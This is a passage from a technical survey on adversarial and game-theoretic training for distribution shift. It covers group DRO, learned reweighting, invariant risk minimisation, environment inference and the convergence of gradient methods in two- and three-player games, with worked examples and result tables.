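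$$\max_{q'}\;\sum_g q'_g L_g-\frac1\eta\sum_g q'_g\log\frac{q'_g}{q_g}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between new and old weights, and η is the step size. Because the weights must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to q′_g has to be the same constant for every group at the maximum. This makes log(q′_g/q_g) equal to ηL_g plus a constant, so

$$q'_g=\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta L_j}}.$$

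For example, take a majority group with weight 0.9 and loss 0.1, a minority group with weight 0.1 and loss 1.0, and η = 1.

1. The majority's weight becomes 0.9 × e^0.1 ≈ 0.995, and the minority's becomes 0.1 × e^1 ≈ 0.272.
2. Dividing both by their sum, 1.267, gives new weights of about 0.79 and 0.21.

The weighted loss rises from 0.19 to 0.29. If the classifier stayed fixed, the minority group would have 62% of the weight after three steps.

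In practice, each training step draws an example from a randomly chosen group. The adversary raises that group's weight according to the loss on the example, and the classifier takes a gradient step scaled by the new weight. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

The result depends heavily on how the groups are drawn. In Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, suppose the groups are the four combinations of label and colour. The game then has a saddle point where the groups have equal weights and the classifier uses only shape. Colour carries no information about the label at these weights, so the classifier cannot do better than use shape. Its loss is 0.56 in every group, so the adversary gains nothing by changing the weights.

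When the groups are the two training environments, the adversary puts all its weight on the one where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, because the loss is higher there. Even in that environment, colour predicts the label better than shape, which is right only 75% of the time, so the classifier keeps using colour. Ahuja and colleagues tested this version and got a test accuracy of 15.2%, compared with 10.5% for ordinary training.

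### The guarantee for convex losses

A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Cross-entropy is convex in the parameters of a linear classifier. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that after T steps

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\;\le\;2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}.$$

ε_T is the gap between the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over training and the lowest possible worst-group loss. The three constants B limit the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Halving the error bound takes four times as many steps.

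The number of steps also grows with m² log m, where m is the number of groups. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) reduces this to m log m, which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. With 64 groups, the new bound is about 64 times smaller.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the game may have no saddle point. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and a single parameter. The best parameter value has a worst-case loss of 0.6. But whatever fixed weights the adversary puts on the two points, minimizing the weighted loss gives a different value, whose worst-case loss is 1.0.

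Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, note that most guarantees for DRO still cover only convex problems. They prove one for a single neuron, a very simple non-convex model, and it applies to the final parameters instead of their average. The squared distance between the learned parameters and those of the best neuron is at most a constant times the best neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small error. They did not try to make the constant small. The bound holds even if some labels are arbitrarily wrong, but it requires the inputs in every group to be well spread out. They also tried their weight update while pretraining a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and describe that experiment as preliminary.

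### When the network fits every group perfectly

A large network can classify every training example correctly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the adversary cannot raise the weighted loss by changing the weights. Sagawa and colleagues saw the consequences on three datasets. Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs, with only 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. In CelebA the network predicts hair colour and gender is the cue. In MultiNLI, a collection of inference pairs, words like "never" are a cue for contradiction. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

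| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on weights | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
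| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting, although they differed by 17 points on Waterbirds.

The strong penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, which kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With ordinary training, the rare group's training accuracy on Waterbirds then fell to 35.7%, while group DRO kept it at 97.5%. So regularisation alone makes accuracy worse for the rare group, and the adversary determines which groups the errors fall in.

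Networks also overfit small groups more than large ones. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples before the adversary compares the groups. With C = 2, which worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.04 for a group of 3,000. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Sampling all groups equally often, without an adversary, came close to group DRO on both image datasets.

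Choosing the penalty and C requires validation data with enough examples of the rare groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) argues that earlier evaluations, including the original one, often had unusually good validation data. In its own tests, the cue was also common in the validation data and the rare groups were tiny, which made tuning unreliable. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO. But Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the cue, so they did not test training with it from the start.

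### Weights without group labels

If nobody has labelled the groups, the adversary could weight individual examples. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) compares its method with an earlier one of this kind by Hashimoto and colleagues. In the earlier method, the adversary can concentrate weight on any set of examples above a minimum size, and the weight tends to go to mislabelled ones.

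To see why, suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on most examples and 0.3 on a group it handles badly. Its loss is 0.05 on most examples and 1.2 on that group. A mislabelled example from the majority has a loss of −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0, so the adversary picks it before any example from the group. If 5% of the data is mislabelled in this way and the minimum size is 20%, the errors take up a quarter of the adversary's weight. If 20% is mislabelled, they take up all of it. A more confident classifier has an even higher loss on these examples, and it can reduce that loss only by becoming less certain or by memorising the errors.

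Lahoti and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping labels in a set of census records, with the minimum size set to 20%. With up to 20% of labels wrong, the two methods performed about equally well for women, the group the researchers tracked. Beyond that, the earlier method's performance dropped sharply, while the researchers' own method declined less.

Their adversary is a small network that reads an example's features and label and returns a score r between 0 and 1. The weight of example i among n examples is

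$$q_i=1+n\,\frac{r_i}{\sum_{j}r_j}.$$

Adding 1 to each weight ensures that every example counts in training, and dividing by the sum of the scores stops the adversary from raising the loss just by increasing all its scores. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give weights of 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 and 4. The classifier and adversary take turns training on the weighted loss.

The adversary computes its weights from the features and label, so it can find regions with many errors but has trouble picking out scattered errors. A more flexible adversary is more likely to overfit to outliers, and a linear one worked best on these small datasets, which cover income (Adult), law school admission (LSAC) and reoffending (COMPAS). The table shows results for the group with the lowest AUC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Neither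 method had access to race or sex.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Any large enough set | The same, tuned for overall AUC | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The method improves only slightly on ordinary training, and it does worse on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the COMPAS labels are noisy, and they also found race harder to infer from the other features there. A linear model guessed race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. These figures partly reflect how common the largest group is in each dataset, so they only roughly measure how much the other features reveal about race.

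A linear adversary is also poorly suited to countering a spurious cue that works in both classes. In Colored MNIST, it would need to raise the weight of red 0s and green 1s, where colour and label disagree. But if its score (before rescaling to the range from 0 to 1) is the sum of a colour term and a label term, the scores for red 0 and green 1 add up to the same total as those for red 1 and green 0. The adversary can therefore score one of the two rare groups above both common groups, but it can't do this for both rare groups at once. The same restriction protects it from random label errors in both directions.

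### Invariance instead of worst-case loss

In Colored MNIST, the reliability of the colour changes between environments, but group DRO doesn't use this information. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to use it. IRM looks for features on which a single classifier head is optimal in every environment. The optimal head for colour is 80% confident in one training environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single head is optimal in both. The optimal head for shape is 75% confident in every environment.

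Checking every possible head would be too expensive, so the practical version multiplies the classifier's output by a number w and asks whether any environment would benefit from changing w slightly:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_e\left[L_e(\theta)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial L_e(w\cdot\theta)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here w · θ means the classifier with its output scaled by w. If the classifier predicts the label from the colour with 85% confidence, a smaller w would lower the loss in one environment and a larger w would lower it in the other, and both environments contribute to the penalty.

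*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such objectives fail if there are too few environments, if the environment labels do not expose the relevant mechanism, or if the features become invariant by losing all information. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, note that the theoretical guarantees need restrictive assumptions, such as linear data and many environments. They also cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat ordinary training.

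### An adversary that invents the environments

Creager and colleagues let an adversary divide the data into environments when none are given. Their method has three steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier, the reference model, which will probably pick up the spurious cue.
2. Keep the reference model fixed and assign each example to one of two environments, so that the IRM penalty for this model is as large as possible.
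3. Train a new classifier on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model uses only colour, the split that most violates invariance puts the examples where colour and label agree in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label perfectly in the first environment and is always wrong in the second. Shape still predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both, because its errors are independent of colour's errors.

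This contrast is much larger than the original one between 80% and 90%. In the rationalisation game by Chang and colleagues, the new split would widen the gap between the two predictors' losses for colour to 0.42. A λ of about 0.33, rather than 14, would then be enough for shape to beat colour.

The table shows test accuracy for Colored MNIST and worst-group accuracy for the other two datasets. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. Step 3 used IRM for Colored MNIST and group DRO for the other two.

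| Dataset | Ordinary training | Inferred environments | Given environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

On Colored MNIST, the inferred environments did slightly better than the original ones, but the difference is within the noise. Creager and colleagues also changed the Adult census data so that race and sex predicted the label in training and the relation reversed at test. Accuracy was 31.1% with ordinary training, 61.3% with the learned weights of Lahoti and colleagues, and 78.8% with inferred environments. This fits the idea that reweighting works better for neglected groups than for cues that reverse at test.

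The method depends on the reference model relying on the spurious cue. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. With fewer than 10% flipped, ordinary training learned the shape and did well, but their method failed. The reference model misclassified the images with flipped labels, so the adversary separated these from the rest and made the shape look like the unreliable feature. As before, mislabelled examples cause trouble because the adversary can assign each example to an environment individually. On Waterbirds, the method worked better with a reference model that had not finished training, possibly because networks learn the background first.

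Someone therefore has to judge whether the reference model has learned the cue, which is hard without labels for it. This makes the reported figures somewhat optimistic, since for CivilComments, Creager and colleagues tuned all methods using worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels.

In this method the adversary moves only once. Creager and colleagues also tried updating the classifier and the environments in turn, as in a generative adversarial network, but saw no benefit. One difficulty is that the classifier should remain invariant across every split found during training, but the adversary provides only the latest split.

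### One player per environment

In the game by Ahuja and colleagues, each environment e is a player with its own classifier head w_e, and predictions come from the average of all the heads. Each player adjusts its own head to minimise the loss of this average on its own environment's data. The game is general-sum, and no player's objective is to raise another's loss. The players conflict only because the best weight for a feature differs between environments.

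The main theorem concerns equilibria of this game. It states that for any given features, the averages reached at Nash equilibria are exactly the heads that are optimal in every environment at once. The proof is short. Suppose environment e would prefer a different head w′ to the current average of n heads. It can turn the average into w′ by changing its own head to

$$n\,w'-\sum_{j\ne e}w_j.$$

So at an equilibrium, the average head is optimal for every environment. Conversely, if the average is optimal for every environment, none can do better by changing its own head, so the game is at an equilibrium.

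The theorem requires that sums and multiples of allowed heads are also allowed, since otherwise a player might be unable to make this move. Linear heads without a limit on their size satisfy the condition. It also does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists, as we can see with heads that use only the colour in Colored MNIST. Let a head's weight be the log-odds it gives to the label that the colour indicates. The first environment wants an average of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, and the second wants log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. If both weights start at 0 and each player takes its best response in turn, we get:

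| Move | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2.77 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Environment 2 | 2.77 | 1.62 | 2.20 |
| Environment 1 | 1.15 | 1.62 | 1.39 |
| Environment 2 | 1.15 | 3.24 | 2.20 |
| Environment 1 | −0.47 | 3.24 | 1.39 |
| Environment 2 | −0.47 | 4.87 | 2.20 |

The average alternates forever, while the two heads drift apart without limit.

Limiting the heads creates an equilibrium, but it may not be invariant. If no weight may exceed 5 in size, the players settle at −2.23 and 5. The average is then 1.39, which is best for the first environment, and the second can't raise it because its weight is already at the limit. This classifier still relies on the colour. Ahuja and colleagues prove that bounded linear heads always have an equilibrium under a convex loss, but that it is guaranteed to be invariant only if no head is at its limit.

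### Oscillations on Colored MNIST

Ahuja and colleagues trained two versions of the game. In one, the features are the pixels, and in the other, an encoder is an extra player that minimises the total loss. The table shows test accuracy with standard deviations over ten runs. The cue is colour in the first three datasets and patches of noise in the last. The best possible accuracy without the cue is 75%.

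| Dataset | IRM | Game on pixels | Game with encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 |
| Colored Desprites | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 |
| Noisy Fashion MNIST | 63.9 ± 11.0 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 |

The games beat ordinary training by a wide margin on every dataset, and their results vary less than IRM's. But on Desprites, and on Colored MNIST with the encoder, their accuracy is about 50%, which is no better than guessing. In those cases the classifier has stopped relying on the colour but hasn't learned to use the shape well.

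On Colored Fashion MNIST, training did not settle, and the training accuracy of the two heads' average swung between about 88% and 75%. The predictions followed colour closely when accuracy was high and had almost no correlation with it when accuracy was low. The two heads had acquired opposite responses to colour, as in the example above. When the first environment's head trained, the remaining errors came mostly from images where colour was misleading, so its updates reduced the average's reliance on colour. The second environment had more images where colour helped, so its head's updates increased that reliance again.

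By the theorem, the game on pixels has no equilibrium on Colored MNIST. The pixels include the colour, and the best way to combine colour and shape differs between the two environments, so no unrestricted head is optimal in both. Each environment's best response also uses the colour. The low state presumably comes from gradient steps that overshoot.

The good test results therefore depend on when training stops. Ahuja and colleagues wait until the oscillations are stable, then stop when training accuracy drops below a threshold chosen by looking at the accuracy curve. This rule works if the drop means that the classifier has stopped using the spurious cue. Whoever applies the rule has to know or assume this, because a drop could equally mean that the classifier has stopped using a core feature.

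### An adversary that sets the penalty

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, return to two players with opposite goals. Total variation measures how much a function changes overall. Here it measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the classifier head across environments, and it takes the place of the original IRM penalty. One player trains the features θ, and the other sets the strength of the penalty through a small network with parameters ω:

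$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\omega}\;\;\mathbb{E}_w\big[L(w,\theta)\big]+\lambda(\omega,\theta)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[\,|\nabla_w L(w,\theta)|\,\big]\Big)^{2}.$$

The expectations are taken over heads w that represent the environments. If the environments are unlabelled, the adversary also learns to infer them from auxiliary information, such as when each example was collected.

Wang and colleagues aim for what they call a semi-Nash equilibrium, in which the adversary plays a best response to the features, and the features are the best choice given that the adversary will best-respond to any choice. Such an equilibrium solves the minimax problem and can exist even when there is no saddle point, as with θ = ½ in the game V = (θ − ω)². They prove that such an equilibrium exists if the functions are continuous and the parameters stay within a closed and bounded set.

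The bound on the parameters matters because the squared term is never negative. For given features, the adversary can only gain by making λ larger, so in theory it would always choose the largest λ the bound allows. Wang and colleagues justify the bound by pointing out that computers cannot store arbitrarily large numbers. A bound that large puts the theoretical solution at an extreme value that training is unlikely to approach.

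They also prove that their algorithm converges, using steps of length 1/k^p at iteration k with p above 1. Steps that shrink this fast guarantee convergence whatever the gradients are, so the theorem doesn't show that the parameters settle at an equilibrium. For p = 2, for example, the step lengths add up to about 1.64, so the parameters can never move further than that from their starting point. If the solution is 2 units away, they will never reach it.

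The measurements are more informative. On simulated data, Wang and colleagues introduced the adversary after 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and used the optimiser Adam, which does not force the steps to shrink in this way. The objective and the penalty became stable within about 400 epochs, and both players' parameters almost stopped changing. On a Colored MNIST dataset, training settled after about 600 epochs, or 300 with a squared version of the penalty. The adversary used the shrinking steps in that experiment, so the fact that it settled is weaker evidence.

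This Colored MNIST has ten digit classes and coloured backgrounds, so accuracies on it are not comparable with those above. Accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.1% with the adversarial λ, and from 95.0% to 96.7% with the squared penalty. The next table shows accuracy in the worst test environment on two other datasets. In this version of CelebA, the task is to recognise smiles, and gender is the cue.

| Dataset | Environments | Fixed λ | Adversarial λ |
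|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | Given | 86.2 ± 2.1 | 88.8 ± 1.7 |
| Simulated data | Inferred | 69.3 ± 9.7 | 78.1 ± 6.1 |
| CelebA | Given | 74.6 ± 1.7 | 75.6 ± 1.7 |
| CelebA | Inferred | 55.4 ± 3.0 | 61.8 ± 5.8 |

With given environments, the gain on CelebA was smaller than the spread between runs. Gains were larger with inferred environments, but the adversarial version still stayed well below the result with given environments.

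## When gradient training of two players converges

The swings in accuracy on Colored Fashion MNIST are typical of games. Gradient descent on a single loss settles if the steps are small enough, but two players with opposed goals can circle an equilibrium or drift away from it. For example, suppose the classifier chooses a number x to minimise V = xy, and the adversary chooses a number y to maximise it. The saddle point is (0, 0), since neither player can change V while the other's number is 0.

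With learning rate η, simultaneous gradient descent-ascent gives

$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x,\qquad x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √(1+η²), whatever the starting point. At η = 0.1 the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, so after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as at the start. With smaller steps they still move away, but more slowly. In the limit of infinitely small steps, they move in a circle.

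The average of the points the players visit can get close to the saddle point even as the players move away from it. Each step moves the players by η times their current position, rotated by 90 degrees, so the length of the sum of all positions is the total displacement divided by η. If we plan T steps and set η = 1/√T, the players' distance from the saddle point grows by a factor of at most 1.65, and the average lies within 2.65/√T of the saddle point (in units of the starting distance). After 10,000 steps, the average is within 0.027, while the players are 1.65 times as far away as when they started. This is why many guarantees, including the one by Sagawa and colleagues for group DRO, concern averaged parameters. Such a guarantee is of little use for neural networks, because a network with averaged weights may compute something quite different from the networks that were averaged.

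A quadratic penalty on each player makes the current parameters converge too. Let

$$V=\tfrac{\mu}{2}x^2+xy-\tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2.$$

It helps to write the two numbers as one complex number u = x + iy. A simultaneous step is then u′ = (1 − ημ + iη)u, and the distance shrinks if

$$(1-\eta\mu)^2+\eta^2<1,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \eta<\frac{2\mu}{1+\mu^2}.$$

For μ = 0.1, the learning rate must be below 0.198. A single player minimising (μ/2)x² could use any learning rate below 20, so the interaction lowers the limit about a hundredfold. Even at the best learning rate, about 0.1, the players need 139 steps to halve their distance from the saddle point.

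The penalty can also move the solution. If the original game is (x − 1)(y − 1), with its saddle point at (1, 1), the same penalties make training settle at about (1.09, 0.89).

### Other ways to take a step

In alternating training, the adversary responds to the classifier's new number instead of its old one, so y′ = y + ηx′. Substitution shows that x² − ηxy + y² then stays constant on V = xy. For η < 2, this confines the players to an ellipse, so they neither reach the saddle point nor escape. With the penalties added, alternating steps converge for every η below 2/(1 + μ). For μ = 0.1, this limit is 1.82, about nine times the limit for simultaneous steps.

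The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to move from the original point. On V = xy this gives

$$u'=u+i\eta(u+i\eta u)=(1-\eta^2+i\eta)\,u,$$

so the distance changes by a factor of √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is below 1 for any η < 1. The trial step lets each player anticipate where the other is going, and this turns the outward drift into an inward one.

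Optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which Juneja and colleagues use to train their checker and generator, makes a similar prediction from the previous gradient. If F(z) contains both players' gradients, each with the sign for descending that player's own cost, the update is

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\big(2F(z_t)-F(z_{t-1})\big).$$

For V = xy, substituting u_t = s^t gives s² − (1 + 2iη)s + iη = 0. For positive η up to ½, the larger root has size √((1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2), which is below 1, so the players converge. They also converge for slightly larger steps, up to 1/√3.

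| Rule, on V = xy | New gradients per step | Distance after 1,000 steps at η = 0.1 | Converges for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 145 times the start | No η |
| Alternating | 1 | About the same as the start | No η |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.007 times the start | η < 1 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.006 times the start | η < 0.58 |

### Gradient reversal as a game with three players

Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training A Game Perspective*, applied this kind of analysis to gradient reversal. They treat the head, the encoder and the adversary as three players. In the notation used here, their costs in the original version of the method are

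$$J_{\text{head}}=L_{\text{label}},\qquad J_{\text{enc}}=L_{\text{label}}-\lambda L_{\text{cue}},\qquad J_{\text{adv}}=L_{\text{cue}}.$$

The gradient steps are the same as before, but an equilibrium is now a point where no player can lower its cost by moving alone. In an example by Acuna and colleagues, the head, encoder and adversary each control one number, h, e and a respectively. The head and encoder share the cost ½(h² + 4he + e² − a²), and the adversary's cost is its negative. The point (0, 0, 0) is an equilibrium, but if the head moves to −1 and the encoder to 1 together, their cost falls from 0 to −1. Gradient descent also follows this direction, so training moves away from the equilibrium. Acuna and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the matrix H + Hᵀ to be positive definite at the equilibrium. H contains the derivatives of all the players' gradients.

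Close to an equilibrium, training follows a linear rule whose matrix is A = −H. Each eigenvalue a + ib of A describes one kind of motion: a negative a pulls the players in, and b turns them. With infinitely small steps, training converges if every a is negative. An actual step multiplies the corresponding part of the error by 1 + η(a + ib), so for convergence we also need

$$\eta<\frac{-2a}{a^2+b^2}.$$

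The penalised game above has a = −μ and b = ±1, which gives the same step-size limit as before, 2μ/(1 + μ²). Acuna and colleagues get a different limit, −2a/(b² − a²) for eigenvalues with |b| > |a|, because they approximate the steps with a differential equation and keep only the first correction in η. The two formulas nearly agree when |b| is much larger than |a|. When |a| is larger than |b|, their approximation gives no upper limit, even though one exists.

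Their numerical example takes L_label = (h + e)², L_cue = −(e² + 99ea − a²) and λ = 1. The matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-2&-2&0\\-2&-4&-99\\0&99&-2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues −2 and −3 ± 2i√2449. (The main text of the paper has a sign error in the first row, which the appendix corrects.) The complex pair has a² + b² = 9 + 9,796, so the learning rate must stay below 6/9,805 ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻⁴. Their own formula gives 6/9,787, which rounds to the same value, but the paper prints 6.2 × 10⁻³ in both places. This is ten times too large. At η = 0.006, inside the printed range, the error grows by 15% per step, or almost a millionfold in 100 steps.

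Acuna and colleagues propose fixing this with Runge-Kutta methods, standard tools for following a differential equation accurately. The simplest one averages the gradient at the current point with the gradient at the point that a full step would reach. They argue that this removes the limit on the learning rate because the first correction in η is zero. But their argument drops the later corrections, which matter when η is large. With z = η(a + ib), the exact multiplier is 1 + z + z²/2. For pure turning (a = 0), its size is √(1 + (ηb)⁴/4), which is always above 1. The method therefore still drifts outwards on V = xy, though much more slowly. The exact limits for their example are as follows.

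| Rule | Gradients per step | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.0059 |
| Runge-Kutta, second order | 2 | 0.0067 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.0107 |
| Alternating, adversary last | 1 | 0.0196 |
| Runge-Kutta, fourth order | 4 | 0.029 |

The improvement is real, but there is still a limit. Extragradient also does better than second-order Runge-Kutta in this linear example, although Acuna and colleagues conclude that extragradient needs small learning rates. By their formula, that conclusion applies only when the pull is stronger than the turning. Their experiments with networks favoured Runge-Kutta, and a linear example with three numbers cannot settle which method is better for networks. The whole analysis also assumes that training starts near a suitable equilibrium, which they acknowledge is hard to check.

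### When each player's own curvature is not enough

The condition on H + Hᵀ is a local version of strong monotonicity, a property behind many convergence theorems. The gradients F are strongly monotone if, for some m > 0 and every pair of points z and z′,

$$\langle F(z)-F(z'),\,z-z'\rangle\;\ge\;m\,\|z-z'\|^2.$$

Small gradient steps from any two points then bring the points closer together, so there can be only one equilibrium and training approaches it. Optimistic and extragradient steps converge linearly, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step over the long run.

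Juneja and colleagues apply this theorem to their game between a checker and a generator. They add to each player's payoff a penalty for moving away from the starting model and a bonus for randomness. These terms make each payoff strongly concave in the player's own policy, and from this they infer that the game is strongly monotone. They then assume monotonicity in their proof of convergence.

The inference is valid for a zero-sum game. Take V = ½x² + bxy − ½y², so that F = (x + by, y − bx). Comparing a point with the origin, the terms in b cancel and leave x² + y², however strong the interaction is. In a general-sum game they need not cancel. Let the players minimise ½x² − axy and ½y² − axy, respectively. Each cost is strongly convex in its own player's number, but

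$$F=(x-ay,\;y-ax),\qquad \langle F(z),z\rangle=x^2+y^2-2axy,$$

which is negative along x = y when a > 1, and along x = −y when a < −1. For a = 2 and η = 0.1, a simultaneous step from x = y moves both players 10% further from the equilibrium at (0, 0). Extragradient and optimistic steps make it about 11%, since anticipating the other player does not help when both are running in the same direction.

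The checker's game is general-sum, so we have to look at its payoffs. Suppose the generator writes a false step with probability g, and a checker that can't tell the steps apart accepts with probability c. Using the payoffs of Juneja and colleagues, the expected values are

$$U_G=gc-(1-g),\qquad U_R=(1-2g)(2c-1).$$

If g rises by δ and c falls by δ, the left side of the monotonicity condition is −3δ² before the extra terms. Juneja and colleagues give both extra terms a weight of 0.01, and together the terms add about 0.16δ² when both probabilities are near one half. They would need to add more than 3δ², which would take weights about 19 times as large. Stronger terms would also move the equilibrium, as the quadratic penalty did above, and keep both models closer to where they started.

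This small version of the game converges, because the generator always gains by writing a false step and the checker then learns to reject. The argument therefore shows only that the theorem cannot explain why training succeeds, not that training must fail. Also, a payoff that is concave in the probabilities of a player's actions need not be concave in the weights of the network that produces those probabilities. Juneja and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists among all randomised policies, but say in a footnote that they do not claim to find it.

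### Best responses that keep changing sign

Players can't always replace small gradient steps with full optimisation, even when the equilibrium is simple. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies norm-bounded adversarial training of a linear classifier in which each player fully optimises against the other's last move.

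Let the label be +1 or −1, and let r be a feature multiplied by the label, so that a positive r is evidence for the right answer. Suppose r averages 0.1, and the adversary can shift it by up to 0.3 on every example. The classifier has a single weight w and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-wr)\big]+\tfrac{\mu}{2}w^2.$$

A feature whose average is no larger than the adversary's budget, like this one, is called non-robust. The sign of w then changes in every round:

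1. Suppose w > 0. The adversary's best response is to lower r by 0.3, which makes its average −0.2.
2. For any positive weight, the average loss is now at least 1 + 0.2w, because max(0, ·) is convex. Setting w = 0 gives a loss of 1, which is better. A slightly negative weight is better still, since the loss starts to fall by 0.2 per unit of |w| while the penalty is negligible. The best response is therefore negative.
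3. The adversary now raises r by 0.3, which makes its average 0.4. By the same argument, the best weight is positive, and we are back at step 1.

If μ = 1 and the feature is small enough that the loss never reaches zero, the best weight equals the average of r. Starting from ordinary training, the weight goes from 0.1 to −0.2, then alternates between 0.4 and −0.2 forever. In the game by Ahuja and colleagues, the environments' heads kept reversing each other's changes in much the same way.

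Yet the game has an equilibrium. If the adversary lowers r by only 0.1, the average of r is 0 and the classifier's best weight for it is 0, so no other shift would help the adversary. Balcan and colleagues prove for any number of features that an equilibrium exists, that the classifier is the same in every equilibrium, and that it gives all non-robust features zero weight. They assume that the features are independent given the label and that their averages are opposite in the two classes. Alternating best responses do not reach this equilibrium because the adversary always uses its whole budget, which turns a weak feature into a stronger one that indicates the opposite class.

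With several features, the result is weaker than the example suggests. A non-robust weight can't keep its sign from one round to the next, but may become zero. The proof that training never settles also requires many non-robust features, a strong enough penalty and a budget more than twice each feature's average. The last condition makes the shifted feature more informative than the original, as with 0.2 and 0.1 in the example.

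The cycle disappears if the classifier takes the adversary's response into account while choosing w. For a linear classifier this response has a formula, and the loss becomes the average of max(0, 1 − wr + 0.3|w|). Any positive w now gives a loss of at least 1 + 0.2w and any negative w gives a higher one, so the best choice is w = 0. Balcan and colleagues compared the two procedures on simulated data with about 2,000 non-robust features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Training that accounted for the adversary's response reached 70% both on clean data and under attack.

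No such formula exists for neural networks, but less complete responses may help. In a test on handwritten 0s and 1s, Balcan and colleagues varied how many gradient steps the classifier took against each set of attacks. With one step, the two procedures were about equally robust. With two steps, the alternating one lost about 10 points of accuracy under attack, and with three it lost almost 20.

### Wide networks and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

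Real networks have neither linear gradients nor convex losses, so theorists look for weaker conditions. A common one is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires a constant C such that

$$f(z)-\inf f\;\le\;C\,\|\nabla f(z)\|^2.$$

The condition allows the gradient to be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. The loss need not be convex and may have many minimisers, but it has no bad local minimum where gradient descent could get stuck. A game satisfies the two-sided version if the condition holds for the classifier's loss with every fixed adversary, and for the adversary's loss with every fixed classifier.

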